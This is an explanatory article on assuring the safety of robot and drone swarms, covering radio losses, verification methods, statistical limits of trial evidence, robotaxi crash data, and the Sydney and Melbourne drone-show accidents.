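Phillips and colleagues get a maximum of 3,968 drones using the first-phase times. The second-phase times give only about 630, because comparing boxes took longer. These radios could support far fewer drones than either figure. Eight drones send 16 messages a second and lose 40% of them, while 3,968 would send almost 8,000. More drones would also compete for the same channel. *Traffic Simulation in Ad Hoc Network of Flying UAVs* (2026) reports a simulation in which losses rose with the number of drones. Phillips and colleagues suggest a protocol that gives each drone its own time slot for sending.

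The limit depends heavily on the radio. *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023) describes an outdoor flight of 100 drones that avoided one another without central control, using WiFi and short status messages designed for ten updates a second. They flew at 6 m/s in two layers 14 metres apart, inside a circle 125 metres in radius. Each drone had about 980 square metres in its layer, nearly the same as in the eight-drone test. Problems with eight drones on a low-power radio are therefore poor evidence that decentralised control fails at 100.

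### The five-message rule

To cope with the losses, Phillips and colleagues ask how many attempts a drone needs to get a warning through. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or 1%. At least one of the five therefore arrives with a probability of

1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%

All five have to arrive before the collision. The look-ahead time T sets how early a box can reveal the danger, and the broadcast delay τ uses up part of that time. Five messages are separated by four cycles, so the longest permissible cycle is

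Tᵥ = (T − τ)/4

The paper's final formula has a plus sign where the line before it leads to a minus. With a plus, a slower radio would let a drone send messages less often, which makes no sense.

The rule leaves no time for braking, since the fifth message may arrive at the moment of collision. A safer version also subtracts the 1.25 seconds that a drone at full speed needs:

| Broadcast delay | Longest cycle under the rule | Longest cycle with time to brake |
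|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s, typical of the first phase | 0.88 s | 0.56 s |
| 1.92 s, the lowest of the eight worst cases in the second phase | 0.52 s | 0.21 s |
| 2.77 s, the highest of them | 0.31 s | None |

The half-second cycle used in flight satisfies the original rule for delays up to two seconds. In the second phase, seven of the eight drones had at least one longer delay. If the rule also allows time to brake, the cycle satisfies it only for delays up to 0.75 seconds.

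With a shorter cycle of 0.31 seconds, the eight drones would send 26 messages a second instead of 16 and might lose more of them. A longer look-ahead adds no radio traffic, but it makes the boxes larger and causes more needless stops.

The 99% applies to messages in only one direction. If one drone gets the warning and stops in the other's path, the other can still fly into it. The chance that both get a warning is about 98%, again assuming that the losses are independent.

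### When losses come together

Radio messages are often lost in groups. Interference may block a channel for several seconds, or a drone may turn so that its frame shields its antenna. Suppose the overall loss rate is still 40%, but after one lost message the next has an 80% chance of being lost too. The chance of losing five in a row is then 0.4 × 0.8⁴, or 16%. To bring the chance of losing every message below 1%, a drone would have to send 18, which takes 8.5 seconds at two a second.

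Phillips and colleagues report the average loss rate but not how many messages the drones lost in a row. A team that relies on the rule should record the longest gap between messages for each pair of drones and use it to set the look-ahead time. It should measure these gaps with the whole group in the air and all other transmitters that will be present in normal operation switched on.

Lost messages also mattered less in the rendezvous test than they would have in a conflict between two drones. When eight drones fly towards one point and all their boxes overlap, each can brake in response to a message from any of the other seven. If losses are independent, the chance of a drone missing all seven messages in one cycle is about 1 in 600, compared with 40% when there is only one other drone. Tests should therefore include conflicts between pairs of drones while the others continue to use the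 radio.

Other swarm functions can tolerate far worse communication. *CC-OPI* (2026) simulated ten drones dividing up 30 tasks while the network lost up to half of their messages. The drones completed almost as many tasks as they did without losses and wasted about 17% more distance, although some conflicts over tasks went unresolved until the drones came close to one another again. Losing messages in bursts made little difference. These results don't carry over to collision avoidance, because drones that come close to one another may collide.

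Reducing the need for messages may be better than sending more. In *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, Schildbach (2025) has robots stay on their own side of a plane halfway between them and keep a contingency path ready. He proves that the robots in the swarm then avoid one another without radio, but he tests this only in numerical examples. The robots still have to sense their neighbours. In *Distributed Lloyd-Based algorithm for uncertainty-aware multi-robot under-canopy flocking* (2025), three drones did so with cameras in a forest and stayed within their safety limits throughout the mission.

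### When the box contains every possible motion

The drones' motion model is simple:

position after time h = present position + velocity × h

The box contains every possible motion only if the errors in position and velocity stay within their allowances and the drone doesn't turn or accelerate beyond them for the full four seconds. Tran and colleagues' proof that the box is large enough likewise assumes a constant control command.

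A hovering drone that accelerates at 4 m/s² moves half a metre in the first half second, 2 metres in one second and 8 metres in two. The 1.5-metre allowance for GPS error covers the first distance, and the allowance for velocity error adds some room. The drone sends a new box every half second, but until one arrives, its neighbours rely on the old one, which the drone may have left. The drone that changed course can still detect the conflict if it receives its neighbour's box, so the danger is greatest when both drones change course or messages fail in both directions.

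A box that allowed for any manoeuvre would be too large to use. In four seconds, the hovering drone could reach 10 m/s and travel 27.5 metres in any direction. With the GPS error, its box would be 58 metres across, while the whole test area was equivalent to a square about 88 metres across. Eight drones could hardly fly there without constant alarms. It would be more practical to make the planner keep each drone inside its last box until its neighbours confirm that they have received the next one. The drones would then manoeuvre less freely, and the confirmations would add radio traffic.

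Musau and colleagues measured how quickly uncertainty enlarges the boxes in simulations of one-tenth-scale racing cars. When they raised the uncertainty in the car's physical parameters from zero to 45%, the total area of the boxes grew about 16-fold. The main controller's share of driving time fell from 80% to 38% because the safety controller took over more often. When the car also had to estimate its own position, the area grew about 240-fold and the main controller drove less than 2% of the time.

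They also warn that a correct box doesn't guarantee an escape, because a car can enter a state from which every path leads to a collision.

### Hovering after the alarm

Braking to a hover ends the danger only if the drone has enough battery and the air around it stays clear. In the Nebraska team's test, the drones had to wait for an all-clear from the ground, so a lost connection could keep them hovering until their batteries ran low.

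Holding a position usually depends on satellite navigation, which the drones also used to calculate their boxes and synchronise their clocks, so losing it is a common-cause failure that affects both the check and the response. *Swarming Without an Anchor (SWA)* (2025) describes outdoor tests in which three hovering drones stopped using satellite positions. They kept formation without colliding by measuring their relative positions, but the group drifted 100 metres at up to 7 m/s, so the "clear air" would have had to extend at least that far.

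### How rare such trials are

Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers that presented new methods for swarm control, verification or task management. Only about 26 (8%) included any outdoor experiment, and about three (1%) used more than three drones outdoors. The sample came from five years of four conferences, so it leaves out work published only in journals, but it still shows a clear shortage of outdoor experiments.

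The extra work of flying in the open air is part of the explanation. *Designing, Deployment and Field Testing of C2Stack for Networked Intelligent Software-Defined UAVs* (2026) reports that all the drones needed licences at an open-air site and had to be recalibrated after the drive there. At another site, they flew inside a netted enclosure and didn't need licences.

Indoor trials remove many of the difficulties that matter here. In *Multi-UAV Deployment in Obstacle-Cluttered Environments with LOS Connectivity* (2025), cameras tracked the drones, a central computer ran the software for all of them and the speed limit was 1 m/s. The indoor flights in *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) show that its method works on physical drones, but provide little evidence of how it would handle wind, GPS errors or a congested radio channel. The paper nevertheless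 treats them as proof that the method transfers to "real-world deployment".

In a recent outdoor trial, *GMM-Based Time-Varying Coverage Control* (2025) flew four drones that used a barrier function to avoid collisions and received their neighbours' positions over a mesh radio ten times a second. *Aerial Robots Persistent Monitoring and Target Detection* (2025) flew 11 drones in one field experiment and five in another, in which three failed one after another. The group adapted, but the experiment assumed that neighbours detect each failure promptly, which is hard to guarantee when messages are lost.

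The six drones in *SwarmNxt* (2026) flew for a total of about two hours without a collision, repeatedly crossing a circle with a radius of only 2.8 metres. This was a demanding test of close flying, including the effects of the air that drones push at one another. But the radio lost only 0.2% of messages, so a drone had a 99.8% chance of getting its first message through, compared with 60% with the radios in the eight-drone test.

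## Testing collective behaviour and counting the evidence

A collision check compares two machines at a time, but queues, clusters and blocked exits can involve many. Engineers won't find these problems by reading one robot's program, so they use mathematical models, proofs, simulations and physical trials. Each method leaves something out, and a long record of successful runs can provide much less evidence than it appears to.

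### A model that counts robots

Suppose a warehouse robot is either moving or stopped. Each second, a moving robot stops with probability 0.1, and a stopped one starts again with probability 0.4. If x is the chance that the robot is stopped now, the chance that it is stopped a second later is

0.6x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.1 + 0.5x

For a robot that starts out moving, this chance is 0.1 after one second, 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it settles at 0.2. If two such robots had no effect on each other, both would be stopped at once 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

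Now suppose they get in each other's way. While one robot is stopped, the other stops with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1. When both are stopped, each starts again with probability 0.2 instead of 0.4. The table gives the chance of each change from one second to the next:

| Stopped now | None stopped next | One stopped next | Both stopped next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| One | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
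| Both | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.64 |

For example, the number of stopped robots goes from one to two if the moving robot stops (probability 0.3) and the stopped one stays stopped (0.6), so the probability of this change is 0.18. In the long run, both robots are stopped 17% of the time, over four times as often as you would estimate from tests of a single robot. The chance that both are stopped together at some point in the first ten seconds rises from 21% to 43%.

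PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, does this kind of calculation for much larger models. The user supplies the states, the probabilities and a question, such as how likely three robots are to stop within a minute. PRISM calculates the answer over every possible run of the model, whereas a simulation samples only some runs and may miss a rare sequence.

Counting the robots in each state keeps the model small. Fifty identical robots, each moving or stopped, have 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a million billion. A model that records only how many are stopped has 51 states.

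However, the model no longer contains the robots' positions, so it cannot distinguish two robots stopped in an empty corner from two stopped in front of a fire exit. The probabilities also have to be right. *Provable Emergent Pattern Formation by a Swarm* (2018) warns that such an analysis is only as good as its statistical approximation and the assumptions behind it. In the example, testing one robot alone would supply the probabilities 0.1 and 0.4 but not 0.3 and 0.2, which apply only when robots meet.

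### Checking every position

A model can include each robot's position if the group is small. On a grid of eight cells by eight, three robots have 64³ possible arrangements, about 262,000, not counting the direction each one faces, and ten robots have more than a billion billion.

*Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) used three robots on a grid of this size to study the alpha algorithm, in which robots wander about while trying to stay within radio range of one another. The paper reduces the number of states by describing the robots' positions relative to one another. Some simplifications can make the model unrealistic. If all the robots move at the same instant, two neighbours can swap cells, which real robots could do only by driving through each other, so the paper leaves that timing out of its results.

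This kind of check is useful for finding design errors because the tool prints the sequence of moves that leads to the bad state. However, the check can't show that a fault absent with three robots will also be absent with 30.

### Proofs for any number of robots

Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every group size at once. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) does this with a cutoff, a number of robots that is small enough to check and whose result also holds for all larger groups.

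In their example, each robot moves forward along its own straight track, in step with the others, and has to halt at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor may be wrong by one position, so the robot halts as soon as the reading is 3 or more. It therefore stops at position 2 at the earliest and position 4 at the latest.

For the systems studied, the cutoff equals the number of different robots that the property mentions, so checking a property of each robot separately takes one robot, and checking a property of every pair takes two. The two-robot check took less than 0.1 seconds. It showed that when one robot halts, all the others are in the target area, however many there are, but that they may not have halted yet, because their sensors can differ. Ordinary model checking did not finish building the model for 90 robots within an hour.

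The result depends on the robots having separate tracks, so that none can block or hit another and each acts alone except in steps that all take together. In a corridor, a third robot can trap two that could otherwise pass each other, and a check of only two robots would miss this.

Later work relaxes some of these restrictions. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) checks one smaller abstract model in place of a swarm of any size and tries the method on the alpha algorithm. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio) gives a procedure for deciding whether a swarm has a given emergent property and applies it to an algorithm that makes robots gather.

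No procedure can verify the safety of every swarm. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) study robots that move between a finite number of places arranged in a circle. They prove that if the robots act at their own pace, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the group is safe for all ring sizes. Such an algorithm does exist if the robots all act in step, or if their control algorithm belongs to a particular class. Real robots rarely act in step, so a team that wants a proof may have to choose a control algorithm that allows one.

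*Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) contains a recent theorem about collisions. It covers a swarm of any size, even if drones join or are destroyed along the way. The drones never come closer than a set distance if two assumptions hold:

- Every drone starts, or joins, at least that distance from all the others.
- At every time step, each drone's safety filter finds a permitted point that the drone can reach in that step.

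The main difficulty is the assumption about the filter, which may find no permitted point in a crowd. The assumption also limits how far a drone moves in one step but not how quickly it can change direction, so it suits slow drones better than fast ones. The theorem holds for any number of drones, but the radio may not have enough capacity for a large swarm. In the paper's tests, the data each drone received grew proportionally faster than the swarm.

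All these proofs apply to a model rather than to the program a robot runs. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, finds that developers often write swarm programs by trial and error, which may leave no precise model to prove anything about. It concludes that high confidence in such software requires several specialised tools.

### Robots as gas particles

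Kinetic theory predicts the behaviour of a gas from the average motion of its particles, without following any one of them. Engineers can treat a large swarm in the same way. If N robots move in random directions over a floor of area A, the expected number of new close approaches per second is

N(N − 1)/2 × 2r × u/A

where r is the distance that counts as close and u is the average speed of one robot relative to another. For robots that all move at speed v in random directions, u is 4v/π. Fifty robots moving at 0.5 m/s over 1,000 square metres would come within a metre of one another about 1.6 times a second. A hundred robots on the same floor would do so about 6.3 times a second, four times as often.

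This takes seconds to work out and needs no simulator, so it is useful for deciding how many robots a floor can hold. Researchers have also made simulated robots move like gas particles, so the swarm spreads out and keeps searching a region after passing large obstacles such as buildings.

The theory gives averages for a well-mixed group. Robots heading for the same door are not well mixed, so the formula would underestimate how often they meet there. The theory also gives no worst case, and an average of 1.6 approaches a second doesn't rule out a jam.

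### The same cloakroom in a model, two simulators and a room

Simulation restores the machines' positions and crowding to the analysis, and physical trials eventually add the real machines. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined both with model checking in what they call a corroborative approach, in which the team checks the same requirement with several methods and compares the results. The idea comes from earlier work on a robot that hands table legs to a person.

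The setting is a small version of the cloakroom that Abeywickrama and colleagues had used in AERoS. Five robots, each 25 centimetres across, search a square room 3.7 metres wide for three carriers and take them to a delivery area along one wall. They move in random directions and turn away from obstacles. The study considers two requirements:

- No robot may enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and at most one may enter an amber zone around it.
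- Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery area, the same limit as in AERoS.

With five robots, one stationary robot is already 20%, so the 10% limit allows none.

Each run lasted 200 seconds. The simple simulator used basic geometry, assumed that robots recognise objects perfectly and removed each carrier once a robot had delivered it. The detailed simulator added friction, collisions and sensor noise, left delivered carriers on the floor, and ran the same code as the real robots. The researchers put averaged data from both simulators into PRISM models and checked about 55 properties. In the physical trials, motion-capture cameras tracked the robots, so errors in the robots' sensors could not distort the measurements.

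| | Simple simulator | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| At least one robot in the red zone | 14 of 200 seconds | 46 of 200 seconds | 73 of 200 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | Not given | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| One robot in the amber zone | Not given | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

All three broke the fire-exit rule, and the violation got worse as the tests became more realistic. The real robots spent about 1.6 times as long in the red zone as the robots in the detailed simulator. The largest gap was fourfold, in the time that more than one robot spent in the amber zone, which depends on robots gathering in one place. Some of the difference may be chance, because there were only five physical trials and ten simulated ones, and Abeywickrama and colleagues report averages without the spread between runs.

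The agreement that the rule fails is not very surprising, because the robots were not programmed to avoid the exit. The red zone covers about 11% of the floor. If five robots were scattered at random, at least one would be in it about 46% of the time, or 92 seconds in 200. The real robots did better than that, probably because they started on the opposite side of the room. A designer could have predicted this failure by comparing the requirement with the program. The researchers propose marking the exit with a radio beacon that the robots avoid.

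PRISM also adds less independent support than a separate method would. Its models contain data from the simulators, so a mistake in a simulator carries over into the model. Averaging 1,000 runs before the check hides unusual runs, such as one in which a robot parks in the exit for three minutes.

The model was more useful for showing that robots in the simple simulator were more often avoiding something than searching, picking up or delivering, a problem nobody had asked about. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that this could lead to livelock. The people doing the checking also noticed that the simulated robots picked up a carrier and then searched for the next one without delivering the first, so the designers added the missing delivery step.

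The requirement limiting stationary robots failed in the model built from the simple simulator, but the physical trials produced evidence only on the fire exit requirement. That evidence was incomplete because the cameras sometimes lost a robot when it was under a carrier. Excluding gaps of under a second, they recorded positions for 79% to 90% of the time. The longest gap for one robot was 22.8 seconds, long enough for it to cross the room several times.

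### Differences between simulation and reality

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) describes software that searches a simulator for collective behaviours that a given type of robot can produce, such as gathering, spreading out and chasing one another in a circle. The researchers first adjusted the simulated sensing and movement to match measurements from real robots. Behaviours found without this adjustment were much less likely to work on the real robots.

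A team can do the same with its own simulator, but it should hold back some physical trials. If the team adjusts the simulator to match every trial, it has none left to test whether the simulator can predict a new one.

Calibrating a single robot isn't enough, because machines of the same design differ. In the first phase of the outdoor trial by Phillips and colleagues, two of the eight supposedly identical drones had worst broadcast times of 0.89 and 0.97 seconds, while the other six had worst times of 0.58 to 0.64 seconds. The researchers did not establish the cause. A simulation made from eight copies of an average drone would have missed this difference.

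Hardware tests also reveal faults that simulation missed in systems other than swarms. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of 30 specialists, describes a robot arm designed to grasp space debris. The team wrote 20 requirements, on matters such as collisions and grip force, and monitored them while the system ran. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation proved to be a problem on the physical test rig. The report describes the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

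Few developers seem to use the more mathematical methods. In a 2025 survey, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 34 people said how they had checked their systems during development. Simulation-based testing was the most common answer, at 20%, and automated model analysis was the least common, at 3%. The sample is small and isn't limited to swarms, but an assessor should expect most of the evidence to come from test runs.

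### What a run of successes proves

Suppose a group fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If 300 trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be up to about 1%. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. For n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one and 6.3/n with two. Fixing a fault changes the system, so a team can't simply add the successes from before the fix to those after it.

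The approximation is good for large n and poor for small n, where the exact formula is better. For the outdoor drone trial, the answer depends almost entirely on what counts as one independent trial:

| Unit | Number | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| A forced attempt | 140 | 2% |
| One drone's part in one eight-drone flight | 48 | 6% |
| An eight-drone flight | 6 | 39% |

Phillips and colleagues improved the software between the two phases, so even the six flights weren't repetitions of the same test. If three of the flights used the final version, the bound for that version is 63%.

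The truth may lie between these cases. Drones in one flight share the weather, the radio channel and the software, but each has its own motors and its own GPS receiver. Statisticians handle partly related trials with an effective number:

effective n = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of trials in each group, and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same group, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always have the same result. Six flights of eight drones give 48 trials. With a correlation of 0.1, these count as about 28 independent trials, and the bound rises from 6% to 10%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as about 11, and the bound rises to 24%.

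If no drone fails, the team has no failures to compare, so it can't tell from the flights which value of ρ is right. It has to argue for a value based on what the drones have in common.

The same arithmetic applies to simulation. A team can easily run 3,000 simulated shows and obtain a bound of 0.1%, but the bound applies only to failures in the simulator. In the cloakroom, 1,000 runs of the simple simulator gave a very precise estimate that was about a fifth of the real value.

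### One show, 1,000 drones

A 12-minute show with 1,000 drones adds 200 drone-hours to the operator's record, but how much evidence those hours provide depends on the hazard.

For motor wear, each drone is close to a separate test. If no motor fails in 200 drone-hours, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5 failures per 100 drone-hours. That record is still compatible with an average of three motor failures in the next show, which also totals 200 drone-hours.

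Interference that blocks the shared radio channel affects all the drones at once, so a show with 1,000 drones counts as only one test for it. After one show without interference, the upper bound on the chance of interference per show is 95%, which is almost useless to the operator. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 shows without interference, all at sites and in radio conditions like those of future shows.

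A show in which the radio works also provides no evidence about what the drones do when it fails. To get that evidence, the team has to cause the failure on purpose, first in simulation and then with a few drones over an empty field.

A bug in the shared software is even harder to test for. Flying the same show 299 times in calm weather may run the same lines of code each time. If the bug appears only when the satellite clock changes or the wind comes from the north, those flights count as at most one test for it.

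### More combinations than anyone can test

A swarm of N machines contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Eight drones form 28 pairs, while 1,000 drones form 499,500, nearly 18,000 times as many. If each pair has a 1 in 10 million chance of colliding during a show, independently of the others, the chance of at least one collision is about 1 in 360,000 with eight drones and about 5% with 1,000.

This exaggerates the risk in most real groups, because distant drones can't collide. If each drone flies near six others, 1,000 drones have only 3,000 neighbouring pairs. That number grows in proportion to the number of drones, as long as larger groups get more space. If the space stays the same, the number of neighbouring pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones, as in the gas model.

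Some faults occur only when at least three machines interact, such as when a drone dodges one neighbour and hits another. Eight drones form 56 groups of three, and 1,000 form more than 166 million. Testers cannot cover every group in a swarm that large, so they should look for the arrangements most likely to cause trouble, such as crossing paths and crowded landings. A proof that each machine needs to consider only its neighbours is especially useful because it lets tests of a small, crowded group support a claim about a large one.

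### What robotaxi mileage can show

Driverless cars have by far the largest operating record of any physical swarm near the public. In 2016, when that record was still small, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* how many miles would be enough to demonstrate safety. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule above, a fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

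Larger fleets have changed how that argument applies in practice. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver.

Researchers also study outcomes more common than deaths. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four American urban areas, up to January 2025, with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The interval is wide because such crashes are rare, but it excludes zero reduction. The mileage was too small to determine whether deaths were also less frequent, because at the 2016 paper's rate, human drivers would have been involved in about 0.6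 deaths over that distance.

The researchers work for Waymo, which has an interest in the result. The crash reports are public because American regulators require them, so outsiders can check the count. The human benchmark involves more judgement, since people don't report every minor crash and the researchers have to estimate how many are missing.

Insurance claims are another measure of safety, and they don't depend on the same crash reports. In *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), from the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, found that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles than human-driven vehicles. However, Waymo took part in this study too, and it covers some of the same driving.

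Together these studies are good evidence that an individual Waymo car injures people less often than a human driver would on the roads where it operates. They are much weaker evidence about faults that affect the whole fleet. A crash rate per million miles treats the miles as separate tests, although all the cars may share a software release, a map and a mobile network. The miles also span several software versions, and a new version may have a defect that could not have appeared in miles driven on older versions.

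Some fleet-wide failures don't produce crashes. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights in a large part of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at about the same time. A car that blocks a junction without hitting anything doesn't raise the crash rate, even if it delays an ambulance.

To measure this risk, an operator would have to count events in which many cars stop or misbehave together, and divide by days of fleet operation instead of miles. A year without such an event gives 365 fleet-days, however many cars are on the road. Even if every day were an independent test, that record would be compatible with an underlying rate of about three such events a year.

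## Deciding what the swarm does when something fails

A gale, a power cut or radio interference can make hundreds of machines take their fallback actions within the same few seconds. They then compete for the same airspace, parking spaces or human help.

### What each fallback action needs

| Action | What it needs | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Grip or spare thrust, and room to stop | A wet road, or a machine following too closely |
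| Hovering | An accurate position, spare thrust and battery | Interference with positioning, strong wind, a low battery |
| Landing straight down | A controlled descent, with clear air and ground below | Drones flying lower down, people, water |
| Returning to base | A position, battery, a clear route and a usable base | Lost positioning, a headwind, other drones on the same route |
| Pulling over | Steering, a view of the surroundings and a free space | Heavy traffic, or other cars that took the spaces |
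| Waiting for human help | A working link and a free operator | A network failure or a backlog of requests |

A machine can start any of the first five by itself, but an operator needs a radio link to the group to make all the machines act together.

To choose among these actions, a team can go through its list of everything the machines share and check which actions a fault in each item would rule out. Losing satellite navigation rules out returning and usually hovering, which leaves landing. A gale can rule out the same two if the motors aren't strong enough to overcome it. For each remaining action, the team then works out how much space, time and help the machines would need if they all took it at once.

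Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts, engineers at Queensland University of Technology, argue in ScienceAlert that an autonomous aircraft should have an emergency landing planned at every point in its flight. It has to find possible sites, choose the one where it is least likely to hurt someone, and reach it with whatever still works. In a group, it also has to avoid the sites its neighbours have chosen.

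### Sydney: a stop, then a return

On the evening of 25 May 2026, up to 1,000 drones took off over Cockle Bay for a show at the Vivid Sydney light festival. Skymagic, the British operator, said in a statement carried by Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video* that an "unforeseen change" in radio frequency followed take-off. Some drones lost accurate positioning and began to land. The pilots sent a stop command to hold the fleet still in the air while they assessed the situation, then brought the unaffected drones back to base.

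The show lost 89 drones. Skymagic first said they had all come down in the water, but *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (Cove, 2026) reported that 83 had fallen into the harbour and six onto the ground and structures, including a bridge. Nobody reported an injury. A spectator quoted by Man of Many saw the drones flash different colours, freeze for several minutes and then try to return, which matches the operator's sequence of events.

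Accounts differ on whether any drones left the safety zone. Skymagic says none did, and the organisers say that, to their knowledge, none landed outside the exclusion zone. A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* thought drones were "well and truly outside their flying zones" and said one fell within metres of people he was with. Another worker said drones nearly hit staff on the marina wharf.

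Both sides could be partly right. A flying zone is normally smaller than the exclusion zone around it, so a drone can leave the flying zone and still land inside the exclusion zone. The wharf may also have been inside the exclusion zone with people working on it, in which case the boundary didn't protect them. The flight logs may not show where the drones actually went, because a drone that has lost track of its position also records the wrong one. The places where the six drones hit land would be better evidence.

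The cause is also unsettled. Skymagic later spoke of outside interference, while the head of the state tourism agency said that nobody had interfered deliberately. Both could be true, since a transmitter can cause interference by accident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, or ATSB (2026), lists the accident under both "collision with terrain" and "datalink", but these categories are not findings about the cause. At the end of May it was still collecting evidence and expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. No final report appears to be public yet.

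About 900 drones apparently got back, which gives some support to stopping the group first and then returning it. But the public accounts don't give the order in which the drones returned or the heights they flew at, so another operator couldn't copy the procedure from them. The fault also affected fewer than a tenth of the fleet. If all 1,000 drones had lost their positions and come down in the same proportions, about 67 would have hit land.

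### How long a returning group can wait

A stop gives the pilots time to think but uses battery. Suppose that s drones can land together, that each batch takes c seconds, and that the drones have T seconds of battery left when the return begins. The largest group that can get down safely is

N = sT/c

If 50 drones can land every 20 seconds and each has five minutes of battery left, at most 750 drones can land before their batteries run out. Hovering for two minutes before the return reduces that limit to 450. A team that plans to use the hover has to include it in the battery reserve or fly fewer drones. This calculation assumes the batches don't interfere with one another, which the team would need to show separately.

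### Melbourne: when hovering stops working

In an earlier Australian accident, on 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in Melbourne, and 427 ended up in the water. In its final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), the ATSB found that the drones had flown into wind more than twice their 8 m/s limit. The report corrects TII's account, which put the losses at almost 350 and blamed a fault.

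The wind reached the limit within seconds of the launch. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were reporting errors, and another 78 began reporting them over the next half minute. The group was still above the launch site at that point. It then began to move out over the harbour, as programmed, where the displayed wind speed rose from 8.3 to 18.5 m/s in 40 seconds.

The pilot tried to make the drones hover. His first command did nothing because he had not selected any drones, and the second, five seconds later, reached every drone still connected. Most of the drones sank into the harbour anyway, while in hover mode and with their motors at full throttle. A quadcopter holds its place in wind by tilting into it, and only the vertical part of its thrust keeps it up. Some drones tilted by as much as 53 degrees, and at that angle only 60% of the thrust is vertical. The ground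 computer lost contact with almost 400 drones in 20 seconds.

The other group actions were no better. The drones had no sensors for avoiding one another, and the ATSB notes that ordering the whole swarm back to the launch site would probably have caused many collisions. Landing straight down was also dangerous because the drones had taken off into ten layers. Cameras recorded some from the upper layers dropping onto those below. By the time contact failed, some drones were hovering, some were returning, some were landing, and seven were trying to continue the show. Each action might be safe for a single drone in calm air, but the combination put drones on crossing paths.

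The warning system also suited single failures better than collective ones. A drone reported an error once it was 0.8 metres from its planned position. The planned gap between drones was about 1.5 metres, and each drone was 0.36 metres wide. If the gap is measured from centre to centre, two neighbours could collide after each drifted about 0.57 metres towards the other, before either reported an error.

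The wind also meant that the show needed a wider safety zone. At the maximum permitted height of about 120 metres, the operator's rules required 70 metres between the geofence and the public. The pilot had left an estimated 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a jetty that anyone could walk onto, and had raised the show to 126 metres to clear a boat's mast. The ATSB calculated that the zone needed to be more than 100 metres wide in the wind the drones met. Because the gale that disabled the drones also carried them further, a team should size the zone for the conditions in which a fallback is likely, not only for those in which a show may start.

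The crew could have stopped earlier if they had known the wind speed. The control software displayed it, but neither pilot knew about the display, and it gave no alarm. The operator's wind plan also allowed for a weather drone to measure the wind at show height, but this wasn't on the crew's checklists. The operator has since added test flights for wind, a second approved pilot and several points during the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The ATSB recommended that the manufacturer add an alarm, which the manufacturer said it was considering.

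The Melbourne swarm lost 85% of its drones and the Sydney swarm about 9%. A stop command worked in Sydney because most drones could still hover. Nobody has shown what the same procedure would have done in Melbourne's wind, so the difference in losses doesn't establish that Sydney's procedures were better.

### San Francisco: cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed and cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer.

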